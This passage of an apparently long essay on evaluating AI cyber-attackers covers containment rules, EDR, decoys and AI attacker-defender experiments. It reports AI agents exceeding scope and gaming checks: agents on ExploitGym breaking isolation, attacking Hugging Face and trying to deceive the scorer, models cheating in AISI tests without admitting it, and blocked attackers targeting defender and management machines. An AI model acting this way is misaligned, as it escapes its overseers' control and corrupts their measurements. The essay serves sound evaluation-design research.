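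Simulator bugs can also distort measurements of stealth. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents a corrected version of CybORG, lists bugs in the original that sometimes hid the attacker's activity from the defender and made detection much less likely on certain machines. An attacker that happened to go through those machines would have scored as stealthier than one that took another route.

Commercial EDR is harder to measure than either, as Prinos and Brush's June 2026 study shows. They built an eight-machine lab around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, and protected it with Microsoft Defender. NodeZero, an automated attacker, broke into the lab. An AI agent then received the results and chose new protective settings for Defender, and NodeZero attacked again. The researchers tested two models as the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, over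 20 attack runs in total. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells NodeZero, though the study's main criticisms are about the difficulty of this kind of measurement.

Defender detected far more than it stopped. In the first and last runs of each trial, between 86% and 100% of the logged attack events matched some detection, but Defender prevented at most about 15% of them. A script that treated every detection as an alert would have acted almost immediately, while one that waited for Defender to block something could have waited far longer, and the same attacker would have received a much better stealth score.

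Some alerts were not caused by the attacker. One of the rules the agents switched on, which targets credential theft, fired 55 times during the study, while NodeZero made 370 attempts at the behaviour the rule was meant to catch. The researchers found that ordinary Windows processes and the cloud provider's management software had triggered most of the alerts. A tester who attributed all 55 to NodeZero would have overestimated the rule's detection rate, putting it at about 15%.

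Defender's behaviour also shifted during the nine days of testing. On 18 May, with none of the agents' settings in place, its automated response component took 111 containment actions during an attack run. Two days later, in the same lab with the same configuration, it took 991. New kinds of containment action also appeared in the logs, which suggests that the product itself had changed. Alerts left over from previous runs probably contributed too. In some early trials, they made Defender shut down later attacks so quickly that the researchers got almost no data. Once the researchers began clearing old alerts between runs, the counts for the remaining starting runs were 2 and 71.

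This is a serious problem for a test of stealth. If two models attack the same network in turn, the second may face a defender that the first has already put on alert. A scripted defender is supposed to avoid this fault of human teams, but it cannot if the underlying EDR retains data from earlier attacks.

It was also difficult to work out what had stopped the attacker. Defender recorded about 4,750 blocks after the starting runs. Settings chosen by the AI agents accounted for 51 of them, and Microsoft's own automated component made the rest. Ranking the two agents by total blocks would mostly have compared Microsoft's component on different days. The agents' share also varied widely between trials. In one trial, the agent's settings produced five of the seven blocks because the automated component made only two.

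The same confusion can arise when the attacker is the system under test. If the script waits ten minutes but the EDR contains the attacker's account after one, the real response delay is one minute. Turning off the EDR's automatic containment would give a cleaner measurement, but Microsoft ships it switched on, so the result would represent fewer real companies. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the contributions of the script and the EDR side by side.

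The automated component essentially contained only the account from which NodeZero began. It left alone the administrator and several other accounts that NodeZero used, so starting from a different account might have produced a different result.

### The cost of false alarms

A script that isolates a machine at every alert would severely disrupt a real company. Prinos and Brush quote Yang and colleagues' figures of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% relate to successful attacks. At that rate, only about 2 to 13 isolations a day would be correct, or about one in 10,000.

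The original data are worse than this suggests. Yang and colleagues calculated the 0.01% from the quieter part of their period, which had about 25,000 alerts a day, so it should not be applied to the days with 134,000. Attacks produced 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or one in 13,000. The November 2021 attack accounted for 1,101 of these, and two other attacks accounted for the remaining 13. Over 19 months, a script that acted on every alert would have responded 14.4 million times to catch three attacks.

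Most of the other alerts were not mistakes by the detection software. About 49% were what the authors call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches activity that has an innocent explanation, such as a security test the organisation had ordered. Another 27% came from real attackers who failed to get in, and the researchers could not explain the rest. Isolating one of the organisation's own machines over a failed attempt from outside would usually be a waste, even though the alert is not strictly a false alarm.

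The centre did automate some responses. A system blocked outside addresses as soon as certain high-confidence rules fired. It handled 45% of all alerts in the later period, but about two in five of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers. The centre could tolerate this because blocking an outside address usually does little harm, whereas isolating a database server that staff are using does much more.

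Suppose the team could tolerate 20 isolations a day. It would have to ignore all but one alert in about 1,250. If it chose at random, an attack that raised 12 alerts, as one of the three did, would have a 1% chance of triggering containment. The November 2021 attack would have had a 59% chance, thanks to its sheer number of alerts. Good filters do better than chance, and the researchers found that all three attacks produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. Still, an attacker can escape notice in a busy SOC while setting off several alarms. (These were network alerts from an unusually open research network, and the authors warn that their findings may not carry over to EDR.)

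In a range without ordinary users, only the attacker is logging in, moving files or scanning the network, so every alert comes from the attacker, apart from noise from the machines themselves. A script can isolate the laptop at the first low-severity alert and almost never be wrong. Real defenders have to find the attacker's alerts among thousands of others. A model that raises 12 alerts would therefore fail the test in the range, though it might well get past the SOC at the supercomputing centre.

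Adding simulated users corrects this but creates another difficulty, because their false alarms can cost the attacker the laptop too. If false alarms arrive at a rate of μ per hour, independently of the attacker, the chance of passing an attack longer than R becomes

```
exp(−(λ + μ)(T − R))
```

An attacker that raises no alerts (λ = 0) can still fail because of false alarms caused by the simulated users. If they cause one high-severity false alarm every ten hours on average, the attack takes 15.4 hours, and R is half an hour, the attacker passes only 23% of the time. In effect, the rule becomes a clock-based one with a random deadline, and it measures speed.

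CybORG's designers have dealt with parts of this. Kiely and colleagues describe Sleep, an attacker that does nothing and so shows how a defender behaves when there is no threat. The later competition puts a simulated ordinary user on every machine and bases most of the score on how the defender's choices affect those users. A defender that restores every machine would keep the attacker out but still score badly.

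### AI responders that contain too much

An AI model in the responder's role could examine the evidence behind an alert before isolating anything. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether models do so. Each episode simulates an attack that begins with a phishing email and moves through stolen credentials towards data theft. The responder has 15 steps in which to read logs, alerts and emails, and it can isolate machines, block internet domains or reset user accounts. Some of the material it reads contains text planted to mislead it.

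Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also contained harmless machines or accounts. The share of episodes with at least one wrong containment ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. A leaderboard OpenSec (2026) published in February added two more models and raised the top of the range to 97.5%.

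These figures count episodes, not individual containments. The four models in the paper made a little over 0.4 wrong containments for each correct one, so about three in ten containments were wrong. The range also exaggerates the differences between the models, because Sonnet 4.5's better score comes largely from acting less often. It contained something in only 62.5% of its episodes. Among episodes with a containment, the share that included a mistake was 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

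GPT-5.2 also acted much sooner than Sonnet, at step 4 on average compared with step 11. A range test that recorded only whether the attacker reached its goal would not count GPT-5.2's wrong containments. In such a test, GPT-5.2 would probably look like the better responder, and the attackers it stopped would look noisier.

OpenSec is a limited guide to real SOCs. Every episode contains a genuine attack, so the results don't show how often these models would isolate machines when there is no attack. The scoring has no penalty for failing to contain the attacker, the study has no human comparison group, and newer models have replaced the ones Barnes tested. But the results suggest that using a model's judgement instead of a fixed script would not, by itself, solve the false-alarm problem.

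### Decoys as a cleaner trigger

Another approach is to choose an alert that ordinary activity rarely sets off, such as one from a decoy, which is a fake file, credential or service with no legitimate use. Anyone who opens a planted file of fake passwords on the file server is probably an intruder, though a backup program or security scan might occasionally open it too. A script that acts only on decoy alerts can respond quickly without constantly isolating the company's machines over false alarms.

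Decoys help only if attackers fall for them. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a Horizon3.ai document aimed at security executives, reports that AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The company showed 21 models 174 snapshots of file listings, web traffic and similar material, and asked which parts they would attack. The human figure comes from 47 people in an earlier study by other researchers. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%, and more advanced models were not reliably better at avoiding decoys. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still chose to attack that trap 73% of the time.

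Horizon3.ai has an interest in these results because it sells security products. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, its chief executive, Snehal Antani, calls well-placed deception the cheapest and most effective way to catch AI hackers. Antani also says in the article that decoys could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", which goes well beyond what the study measured.

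The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that the models made a single judgement about a static snapshot, with no tools and no memory of earlier steps. Marking a suspicious line also carried little risk for them, whereas an attacker in a live network might lose its foothold. The models also marked 78% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the human participants, so part of the difference may be that the models marked more lines overall.

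If the rates did carry over to live attacks, a few decoys would be enough to detect most attackers. With three on the attacker's route and an independent 78.5% chance of touching each, an AI model would avoid all three only 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a human hacker. Assuming independence favours the decoys, because a model that recognises one and leaves it alone may well do the same with the next. An attacker that finishes within R would still pass, regardless of how many decoys it touched.

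This rule would also test only whether the attacker can tell a decoy from a real target and acts on that judgement, which is narrower than stealth. An attacker could flood the network with failed logins and never trigger containment, provided it left the planted files alone. Results may depend heavily on what the attacker has been told about the defences. hrbrmstr describes an experiment by the security company Tracebit in which AI attackers did much worse once they knew that decoys might be present. By contrast, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking tool that correctly identified decoy systems 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

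## What changes when the attacker knows the rule

Telling an attacker about a containment rule can change its score, just as telling it about decoys can. The pass rates calculated so far mostly assume the attacker knows nothing about the rule.

### Told, warned or left to find out

Suppose the prompt tells the attacker in the five-machine network that it will lose the laptop after 60 minutes. A good attacker will plan around that deadline. Say one route to the protected file takes 90 minutes and works 90% of the time, while another takes 40 minutes and works half the time. An attacker that doesn't know about the deadline should take the first route and will always fail, whereas one that knows should take the second and will pass half the time. Both attackers work at the same speed, so the difference in their results comes from planning to the deadline.

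Recording undefended runs and applying deadlines to them afterwards is a limited shortcut, because a model that knows its deadline might work differently. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0 of 12 at four hours on Zero Energy, but that deadline was hypothetical and applied afterwards, so the model had no reason to aim for it.

If the prompt states the alert-triggered rule instead, the attacker knows that medium-severity alerts are harmless and that it keeps the laptop for ten minutes after a high-severity one. It should therefore leave actions that might raise a high-severity alert until the end where it can. Suppose an attack takes 200 actions over two hours, and 40 of them each have a 2% chance of raising such an alert. If the 40 are spread evenly, about 37 come before the last ten minutes, when an alert can still stop the attack, and the attacker passes 47% of the time. If it can schedule 16 of the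 40 in the last ten minutes, only 24 come earlier, and it passes 62% of the time. It raises just as many alerts on average, so the 15-point gain comes from better scheduling.

A vaguer prompt might include only the fact that somebody is defending the network, so the attacker has to guess whether to hurry or be quiet. If it works more slowly and quietly, it will usually do better under the alert-triggered rule and worse under the clock-based one. Under either rule, the score depends heavily on how cautious the model is by default.

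A warning may also have little effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender and told the attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. The attacker, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was noisy anyway, and on one network the defender counted 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The researchers concluded that their results probably overstate how well the defender would detect a realistic attacker.

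An attacker that gets no information about the containment rule can learn it only by losing machines. If the first loss ends the run, the attacker can't use what it learned. Inferring the rule helps when the attacker gets another time window, holds a second machine or can leave notes for a later attempt.

A fixed schedule is fairly easy to infer, because a laptop that disappears at 60, 120 and 180 minutes will probably disappear again at 240. An alert-triggered rule is harder to infer. At 100 actions an hour, the attacker performs about 17 more actions during the ten-minute response delay, so the action that raised the alert is well back in its log by the time containment happens. The attacker may attribute the containment to a harmless action, or mistake an ordinary crash for containment. A model that does better in later windows may only have learned more about the defender, without becoming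 faster or quieter.

### FlipIt, a game about timing

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, analysed how much an opponent gains from learning a defender's timing. In their game, a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Whoever moved last controls it. For the defender, a move might be reimaging the server, and for the attacker it might be a new break-in. Every move succeeds at once but has a cost. Neither player can see the other's moves, and a player discovers who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it controls the resource, minus its average spending on moves.

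Suppose the defender reimages a server exactly every 60 minutes. The attacker breaks in once an hour, and each break-in subtracts the equivalent of six minutes of control from its score. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, its break-ins fall on average halfway between resets, so it controls the server half the time and scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

If each break-in also reveals when the last reset happened, the attacker soon works out the schedule and breaks in immediately after every reset. It then controls the server almost all the time and scores about 0.9, while the defender keeps resetting it with almost no effect.

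The defender can prevent this by choosing each interval at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 60 minutes. This distribution is memoryless, which means that the chance of a reset in the next minute is always about 1.7%, however long ago the last one happened. Knowing the time of the last reset therefore says nothing about the next. If resets come at an average rate of λ per hour and the attacker breaks in every δ hours, its share of control is

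```
(1 − exp(−λδ)) / (λδ)
```

With one reset and one break-in per hour, the attacker has control 63% of the time, for a score of 0.53. It can raise its score to about 0.59 by breaking in every 32 minutes, but knowing when past resets happened cannot raise it further. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that an attacker facing this defender should break in at regular intervals, or give up if each break-in lowers its score too much.

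Against the attacker that never learned the schedule, random timing did worse than strict timing, raising the attacker's share of control from 50% to 63%. The paper also proves that, at a given average rate, a periodic schedule with a random starting point beats random intervals if the opponent gets no feedback during the game. Strict timing is therefore a good choice only if the attacker cannot learn. In the researchers' simulations against a learning attacker, waiting for a fixed time and then a random one raised the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely random timing, depending on the costs.

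The defender can also reset so often that attacking stops being worthwhile, which in this example takes more than ten resets an hour. This works only if the attacker has a reason to limit its effort, and a model in a range test has little reason to do so unless the tester limits its attempts or tokens.

### From control to a completed attack

FlipIt rewards the attacker for every minute of control, whereas a range test usually measures whether the attacker reached a goal once. An attacker in a range also tends to notice when it loses a machine, so it can return promptly even when resets come at random times. Random timing only keeps it from knowing how long it has before the next reset.

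The table shows the chance of finishing a task before the next reset, if nothing carries over from one window to the next:

| Time needed | Reset every 60 minutes, attacker starts at a random moment | Reset every 60 minutes, attacker starts just after a reset | Random resets averaging 60 minutes, any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 100% | 61% |
| 75 minutes | 0% | 0% | 29% |

Random resets remove the whole advantage of good timing on the 30-minute task, but they help the attacker on the 75-minute task. A strict schedule made the longer task impossible, while random resets leave some intervals that happen to be long enough to finish it. The attacker would have a better than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, according to the formula for repeated resets.

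A tester could limit the role of luck by drawing each reset interval at random, uniformly between 30 and 90 minutes. No task longer than 90 minutes could then succeed. But an attacker that started a 30-minute task just after a reset would always have time to finish it, so it would regain part of its timing advantage.

### Clocks, events and hybrids

Researchers have studied the same choice of trigger in moving-target defence, which keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) divide these defences into time-based ones, which change the system at fixed or variable intervals; event-based ones, which react to signs of an attack; and hybrids of the two. They recommend a fixed interval when the defender knows little about the attacker's actions. Once the defender can recognise the attack,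 they prefer event-based changes because these use fewer resources.

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) also argues that a defence needs a random element, because an attacker can easily learn a deterministic pattern over time.

Events other than alerts can also trigger containment. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) gives the example of a system that changes after every megabyte of data it receives. A range could use a similar trigger, but the test would measure neither speed nor stealth, because an attacker that sent very little data could avoid containment however long it took and however many alerts it set off.

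In the five-machine network, a hybrid rule could isolate the laptop ten minutes after a high-severity alert, or at 60 minutes if no alert has led to containment by then:

```
pass if T < the smaller of τ and A + R
```

An attacker that knows this rule has to balance avoiding alerts against finishing in time. A pass shows that it stayed within both limits, but a failure is hard to interpret unless the log records whether the clock or an alert triggered containment.

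### When attempts share information

FlipIt has a single attacker that learns from its own moves. An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once, and if the copies can communicate, they can learn from each other's failures.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

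Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents. In a range with an alert-triggered rule, one copy of an agent could set off an alert on purpose and report how long it kept access to the laptop. The other copies would then know the response delay, and the tester could no longer treat their results as independent.

The software environments the agents ran in restarted from time to time, and the agents also tried to understand these resets. They posted more than 1,500 automated messages to track the resets, hoping to predict or trigger them, but METR describes a long history of failures. So agents do sometimes try to infer a rule from machines that disappear.

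They had read the published ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers without using that flaw, and METR believes that submitting those answers would have earned full marks, because OpenAI ran no such check. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A false belief about a containment rule could distort a score in the same way, for example if a model rushed to meet a deadline that existed only in an earlier version of the test.

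METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it expects some of their errors remain in its account. ExploitGym was also an unusual setting, since its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR says impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. A deadline too short for any available route would also make a task impossible, so testers who set deadlines should watch for the same behaviour.

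### A secret rule may not stay secret

An agent may also look for the rule without help from other agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model it examined had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

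Common forms of cheating included probing the evaluation software and attacking machines outside the test. AISI did not report any model looking for a containment rule. But a scripted defender is part of the evaluation software, and its settings contain the deadline or the list of alerts that trigger containment.

In an early experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and the defender shared a management machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions and used the administrator passwords in them to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. When blocked attackers began to target the defender's machine, the researchers also had to declare it out of scope.

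A tester can't rely on asking the model whether it knew the rule. In AISI's study, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand, which takes time, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. A simpler precaution is to keep the script and its settings on a machine the attacker cannot reach.

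### What to disclose, randomise and keep fixed

Every model should get the same information about the defender, and the tester should publish the exact wording. The test is worth running twice, once with the full rule in the prompt and once with only a warning that a defender exists. The difference between the two scores shows how well a model uses the details of the rule. Both prompts should state which machines the model may attack.

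If the timing is random, the tester loses little by disclosing how the script chooses it, provided the actual times stay secret. FlipIt's memoryless defender stays protected even when the attacker knows the distribution of its move times. Van Dijk and colleagues found that, for some combinations of costs, a defender did better after revealing its strategy, because the attacker then moved at a different rate.

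Randomising the deadline or the response delay is useful when the attacker gets several windows or when information might pass between attempts. In a test with single, isolated runs and an attacker that doesn't know the rule, it mostly adds noise. A tester who uses random times can draw one list in advance and use it for every model, so that no model gets easier deadlines by luck. The list needs replacing once it is public, because later models may have been trained on it.

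Across runs, testers should hold constant the detection rules, the alert severity that triggers containment, the containment action and what the attacker remembers between attempts. AI defenders make this difficult. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot predict an AI defender's responses, but also that the quality of the defence varies from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. A script that randomises only its timing is less varied, but the tester knows exactly what changed.

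The tester also needs a fixed policy on communication between runs. If 12 runs exchange messages, whether the tester allowed it or discovered it afterwards, they should count as one attempt by a group of 12.

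## What experiments with responding defenders show

No published experiment appears to have tested a clock-based rule and an alert-triggered rule against the same AI attacker on the same network. Researchers have compared scheduled responses with detection-based ones in tests without an AI attacker, and they have tested AI attackers against defenders that used both.

### Schedules against detection

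The nearest comparison comes from research on services that keep running while an intruder controls some of their servers. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) compares TOLERANCE, a system that uses signs of intrusion to decide when to restore a server, with one that restores servers at fixed intervals. TOLERANCE recovered from intrusions about ten times as fast. When the fixed interval was 15 time steps, the two systems restored servers about equally often, so TOLERANCE's advantage came from better choices of which servers to restore and when. When the interval was 5 steps, TOLERANCE restored servers less often and still recovered sooner.

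If a defender recovers the server every 15 steps, an intruder who arrives at a random moment keeps it for seven or eight steps on average, regardless of how many alerts the intruder raises. TOLERANCE can act sooner only if its detector picks up signs of the intrusion, so an intruder who raised few alerts would presumably reduce its advantage over the fixed schedule.

The fixed schedule is a fair baseline, since *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists more than a dozen earlier systems that used one, including SCIT and Castro and Liskov's design. It also describes a hybrid that keeps the schedule but adds a spare server when alerts reach twice their expected level. TOLERANCE also recovered about ten times as fast as the hybrid, probably because adding a server doesn't remove the intruder from the others. A later method in *Adaptive Network Security Policies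 via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) also recovered from attacks more effectively than a periodic schedule. These results describe how well the defender recovers, so they don't show which attackers would pass a test under each rule.

*MTD-Playground* (2026) tests a clock on its own, using a moving-target defence that changes the network at fixed intervals but doesn't take any machine away. Across three kinds of attack, 4% to 20% of attempts succeeded when the network changed every 10 seconds, and 54% to 73% when it changed every 30. Scanning the undefended network took about 15 to 17 seconds, which is too long for a 10-second window but not for a 30-second one. The jump in success is therefore roughly what one would expect if success depends on whether the longest stage of an attack fits between changes. The attack that skipped one of the scans was least affected by the 10-second schedule.

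The best example of an alert-triggered script comes from *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing decoys on simulated networks. The script plants decoys and restores any machine that interacts with one. Most of the attackers were also scripts. Unmonitored decoys slowed these attackers but rarely stopped them within the 75-minute limit, whereas defenders that reacted stopped many of them.

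Better detection greatly reduced the attackers' success. On a copy of the network from the 2017 Equifax breach, two scripted attackers achieved 86% and 99% of their goals against one arrangement of decoys. Adding more detailed monitoring of each machine cut those figures to 3% and 0%, even though the attackers made no more detectable noise than before.

Singer and colleagues also tried an AI attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is very weak by current standards. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 against each of three decoy defences. An attacker with a 20% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so the difference could be luck. The attacker also failed in all 10 runs against decoys that triggered no response, so there is no evidence that restoring machines helped against this attacker.

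A faster response can also catch fewer attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which an AI model judged 73 attack cases. When a human reviewed every alert, the simulated responder contained 32 cases, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model's confident verdicts automatically triggered containment or closed the alert, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the responder contained only 17 cases because the model had closed some alerts about real attacks. An attacker that needed several hours would therefore probably do better against the faster responder, though one that needed 15 minutes might do worse.

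### Small networks and a race against hardening

The fullest test with an AI attacker is the April 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that the researchers' company, Alias Robotics, developed for customers who can't send data to an outside provider. These defenders chose their own actions, so the study doesn't test either rule directly, but readers can use the reported timings to compare each result with the two rules.

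The smaller tests used two networks from MHBench, a platform that came out of Singer and colleagues' work. One had 6 machines and the other 30, with one flag for each machine, and every session lasted 60 minutes. The researchers tried protecting a single machine and protecting all of them:

| Protection | 6 machines: flags taken | 6 machines: first flag | 30 machines: flags taken | 30 machines: first flag |
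|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 29 min | 20 | 22 min |
| One machine | 4 | 38 to 53 min | 18 to 21 | 23 to 51 min |
| Every machine | 0 | Never | 0 | Never |

The defenders that covered every machine won by hardening the network, closing off ways in before the attacker could use them. Alias2-mini finished its first round of hardening in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus 4.6 in 4 to 15. With no defender present, the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to take a flag.

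This looks like a race against a clock. The defenders did their hardening whether or not the attacker had raised an alert, and they finished before it would have taken anything. In the notation of the clock-based rule, τ was at most 15 minutes and T at least 22. A perfectly silent attacker working at the same pace would very likely have scored zero as well, so the result says little about stealth. (The match isn't exact, because hardening doesn't take away a machine the attacker already has. An attacker that had got far enough in the first three minutes might have kept its position.)

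The defenders were also not penalised for disrupting the network. On the 30-machine network, their blocking rules made every server unreachable, which would be an outage at a real company. The later CybORG competition would have penalised this heavily.

The runs with one protected machine show how much luck can affect whether an attacker meets a deadline. In two of them, the defender was on a database server that the attacker never reached, so it can't have affected the attack much. The attacker took its first flag after 26 minutes in one run and 51 minutes in the other, and finished both with 20 flags, the same as with no defender. A clock-based rule with a 45-minute deadline would have passed the attacker in the first run and failed it in the second.

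The attacker also seems to have captured nearly all the flags at about the same time. The researchers' table gives 29 and 22 minutes as the times of the first flag, but according to their text, the attacker had all 6 flags, or all 20, by about those times. If so, an attacker facing no defender would have had no flags at a 20-minute deadline and nearly all the flags it ever got at a 30-minute one.

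### A military network and containment after 48 minutes

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger ranges from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. On both, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a full map of the network and administrator passwords for every machine. The attacker started with only an entry point and had to discover the rest.

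One range imitated two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines between them. The Opus 4.6 defender spent its head start tightening the outer firewalls and removing malware that the range's designers had planted. The attacker then began scanning and guessing passwords. The defender recognised the attack after 32 minutes, by which time it had 4,157 alerts to look at. It finished blocking the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in but never took control of a machine.

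This is close to an alert-triggered rule, because the alerts led to the response. A + R was 48 minutes, and A was a little less than the 32 minutes, because the first alert must have come earlier. An attacker that raised fewer alerts might have had longer.

When alias2-mini took over as defender, the attacker compromised no machines in 4 hours 39 minutes, even though alias2-mini never detected it. alias2-mini put some of its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls, and it watched the wrong part of the network. The network's survival therefore doesn't prove that containment saved it. The researchers credit strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were there from the start.

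In one undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took 3 of the 15 machines, all firewalls. Full control of both organisations took about 48 hours over several sessions. At that pace, a clock-based rule that cut the attacker off after 48 minutes, or even four hours, would also have kept it from its goal. The defended run does show that the attacker was noisy, but the attacker's failure isn't evidence of that, because a quiet attacker working at the same speed would probably have failed too.

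### An enterprise network and detection without containment

The other range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. In the better of two undefended sessions, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, and the session lasted 4 hours 11 minutes. The defended runs went as follows:

| Defender | Time to first detection | Containment | Length of run | Machines taken |
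|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Opus 4.6 | About 2 h | Never | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| alias2-mini | About 20 min | Never | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |

Alias2-mini noticed the attacker about 100 minutes sooner than Opus 4.6 did but achieved almost nothing with the extra time. It started 66 agents in parallel, but most of them worked on things the attacker wasn't using. It left the company's passwords unchanged, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. Under the alert-triggered rule, A was 20 minutes but R never ended, so the early alert did not lead to containment. Prinos and Brush's study of commercial EDR found a similar gap between what the software detected and what it stopped.

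Opus 4.6 did better by changing the company's passwords, which forced the attacker to find new ones. But it left default passwords on its own monitoring tools, and their logs contained one of the new administrator passwords. The attacker found that password in the logs and took over the company's accounts.

The researchers describe this as tripling the time to compromise, but whether it tripled depends on which event counts as compromise. They report that the attacker facing Opus 4.6 extracted the password data for the whole domain after about four and a half hours, and that the entire run lasted 12 hours 9 minutes. Against alias2-mini, the attacker reached the same step after 1 hour 44 minutes. Opus 4.6 does seem to have slowed the attacker down, but a tester who chose the password data as the goal would report a much shorter time than one who waited for the attacker to finish with every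 machine.

The reduction from 11 machines to 6 is even less certain. In the other undefended session, the attacker also took only 6 of 13, although some workstations had crashed and it could not reach them. One run for each defender is too few to show how much of the difference came from the defence.

After about eight hours, the attacker's record of its own work approached the limit of what the model could read at once, so the software shortened it. The attacker then lost track of some passwords and reran scans it had already done. A defender that can prolong an attack past that point may gain more time than its own actions would explain. This extra gain would be smaller against a model that could read more at once.

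The head start matters on both large ranges. The researchers call it critical to defending the military network, because the firewalls were ready when the first scans arrived. Neither of the two simple scripts gives the defender a head start. A real company has years to prepare, but it can't tell when the last half-hour before an attack has begun.

### What blocked agents did next

In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' work, blocked attackers targeted the defender's computer, the cloud platform that hosted the simulated machines, and the network the researchers used to manage that platform. The researchers had to put all three out of scope, much as a client does when hiring human testers.

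OpenAI describes another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside one of AISI's ranges while looking for a way into it. AISI thinks one cause may have been that nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet.

Containment makes this sort of behaviour more likely to matter because it blocks agents from making progress. The attacker on the military network worked normally for 48 minutes, then spent six hours in which nothing it was permitted to do succeeded. A script that ends the run at the first containment avoids most of the risk. If the script instead resets machines and lets the attacker continue, that risk remains, and the results may also be wrong, since an agent that reaches the management network could find a way to undo the containment.

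### Five imitated groups and a measure of stealth

In June 2026, some of the same researchers used the two large ranges again and measured stealth directly. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) prompted Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked hacking groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (Russia), APT41 (China) and Lazarus (North Korea). Each imitation attacked each range twice, once against an Opus 4.6 defender and once against an alias2-mini defender, making 20 experiments. The defender again had a 30-minute head start.

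They scored stealth as the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first sign of having noticed, which could be an alert, a log entry or a response. On the enterprise range, the results were:

| Imitated group | Opus 4.6 defender: first detection | Machines lost | alias2-mini defender: first detection | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 6 | 8 min | 12 |
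| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 3 | 35 min | 6 |
| APT41 | 21 min | 4 | Never | 11 |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 | 2 h | 10 |
| Lazarus | Never | 8 | Never | 10 |

Balassone and colleagues call detection time "a poor predictor of outcome", and the extreme cases support this. The attacker that the defender noticed soonest, after 8 minutes, still took all 12 machines. The imitation of Lazarus took over the whole domain in 84 minutes, and the Opus 4.6 defender never noticed.

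Stealth may still be weakly linked to the number of machines an attacker takes. The three undetected attackers on this range took between 8 and 11 machines each, an average of about 9.7, while the seven detected ones averaged 6.1. But two of the three undetected attackers faced alias2-mini, a defender that lost more machines in general. Ten runs are too few to separate the effect of stealth from the effect of a weaker defender.

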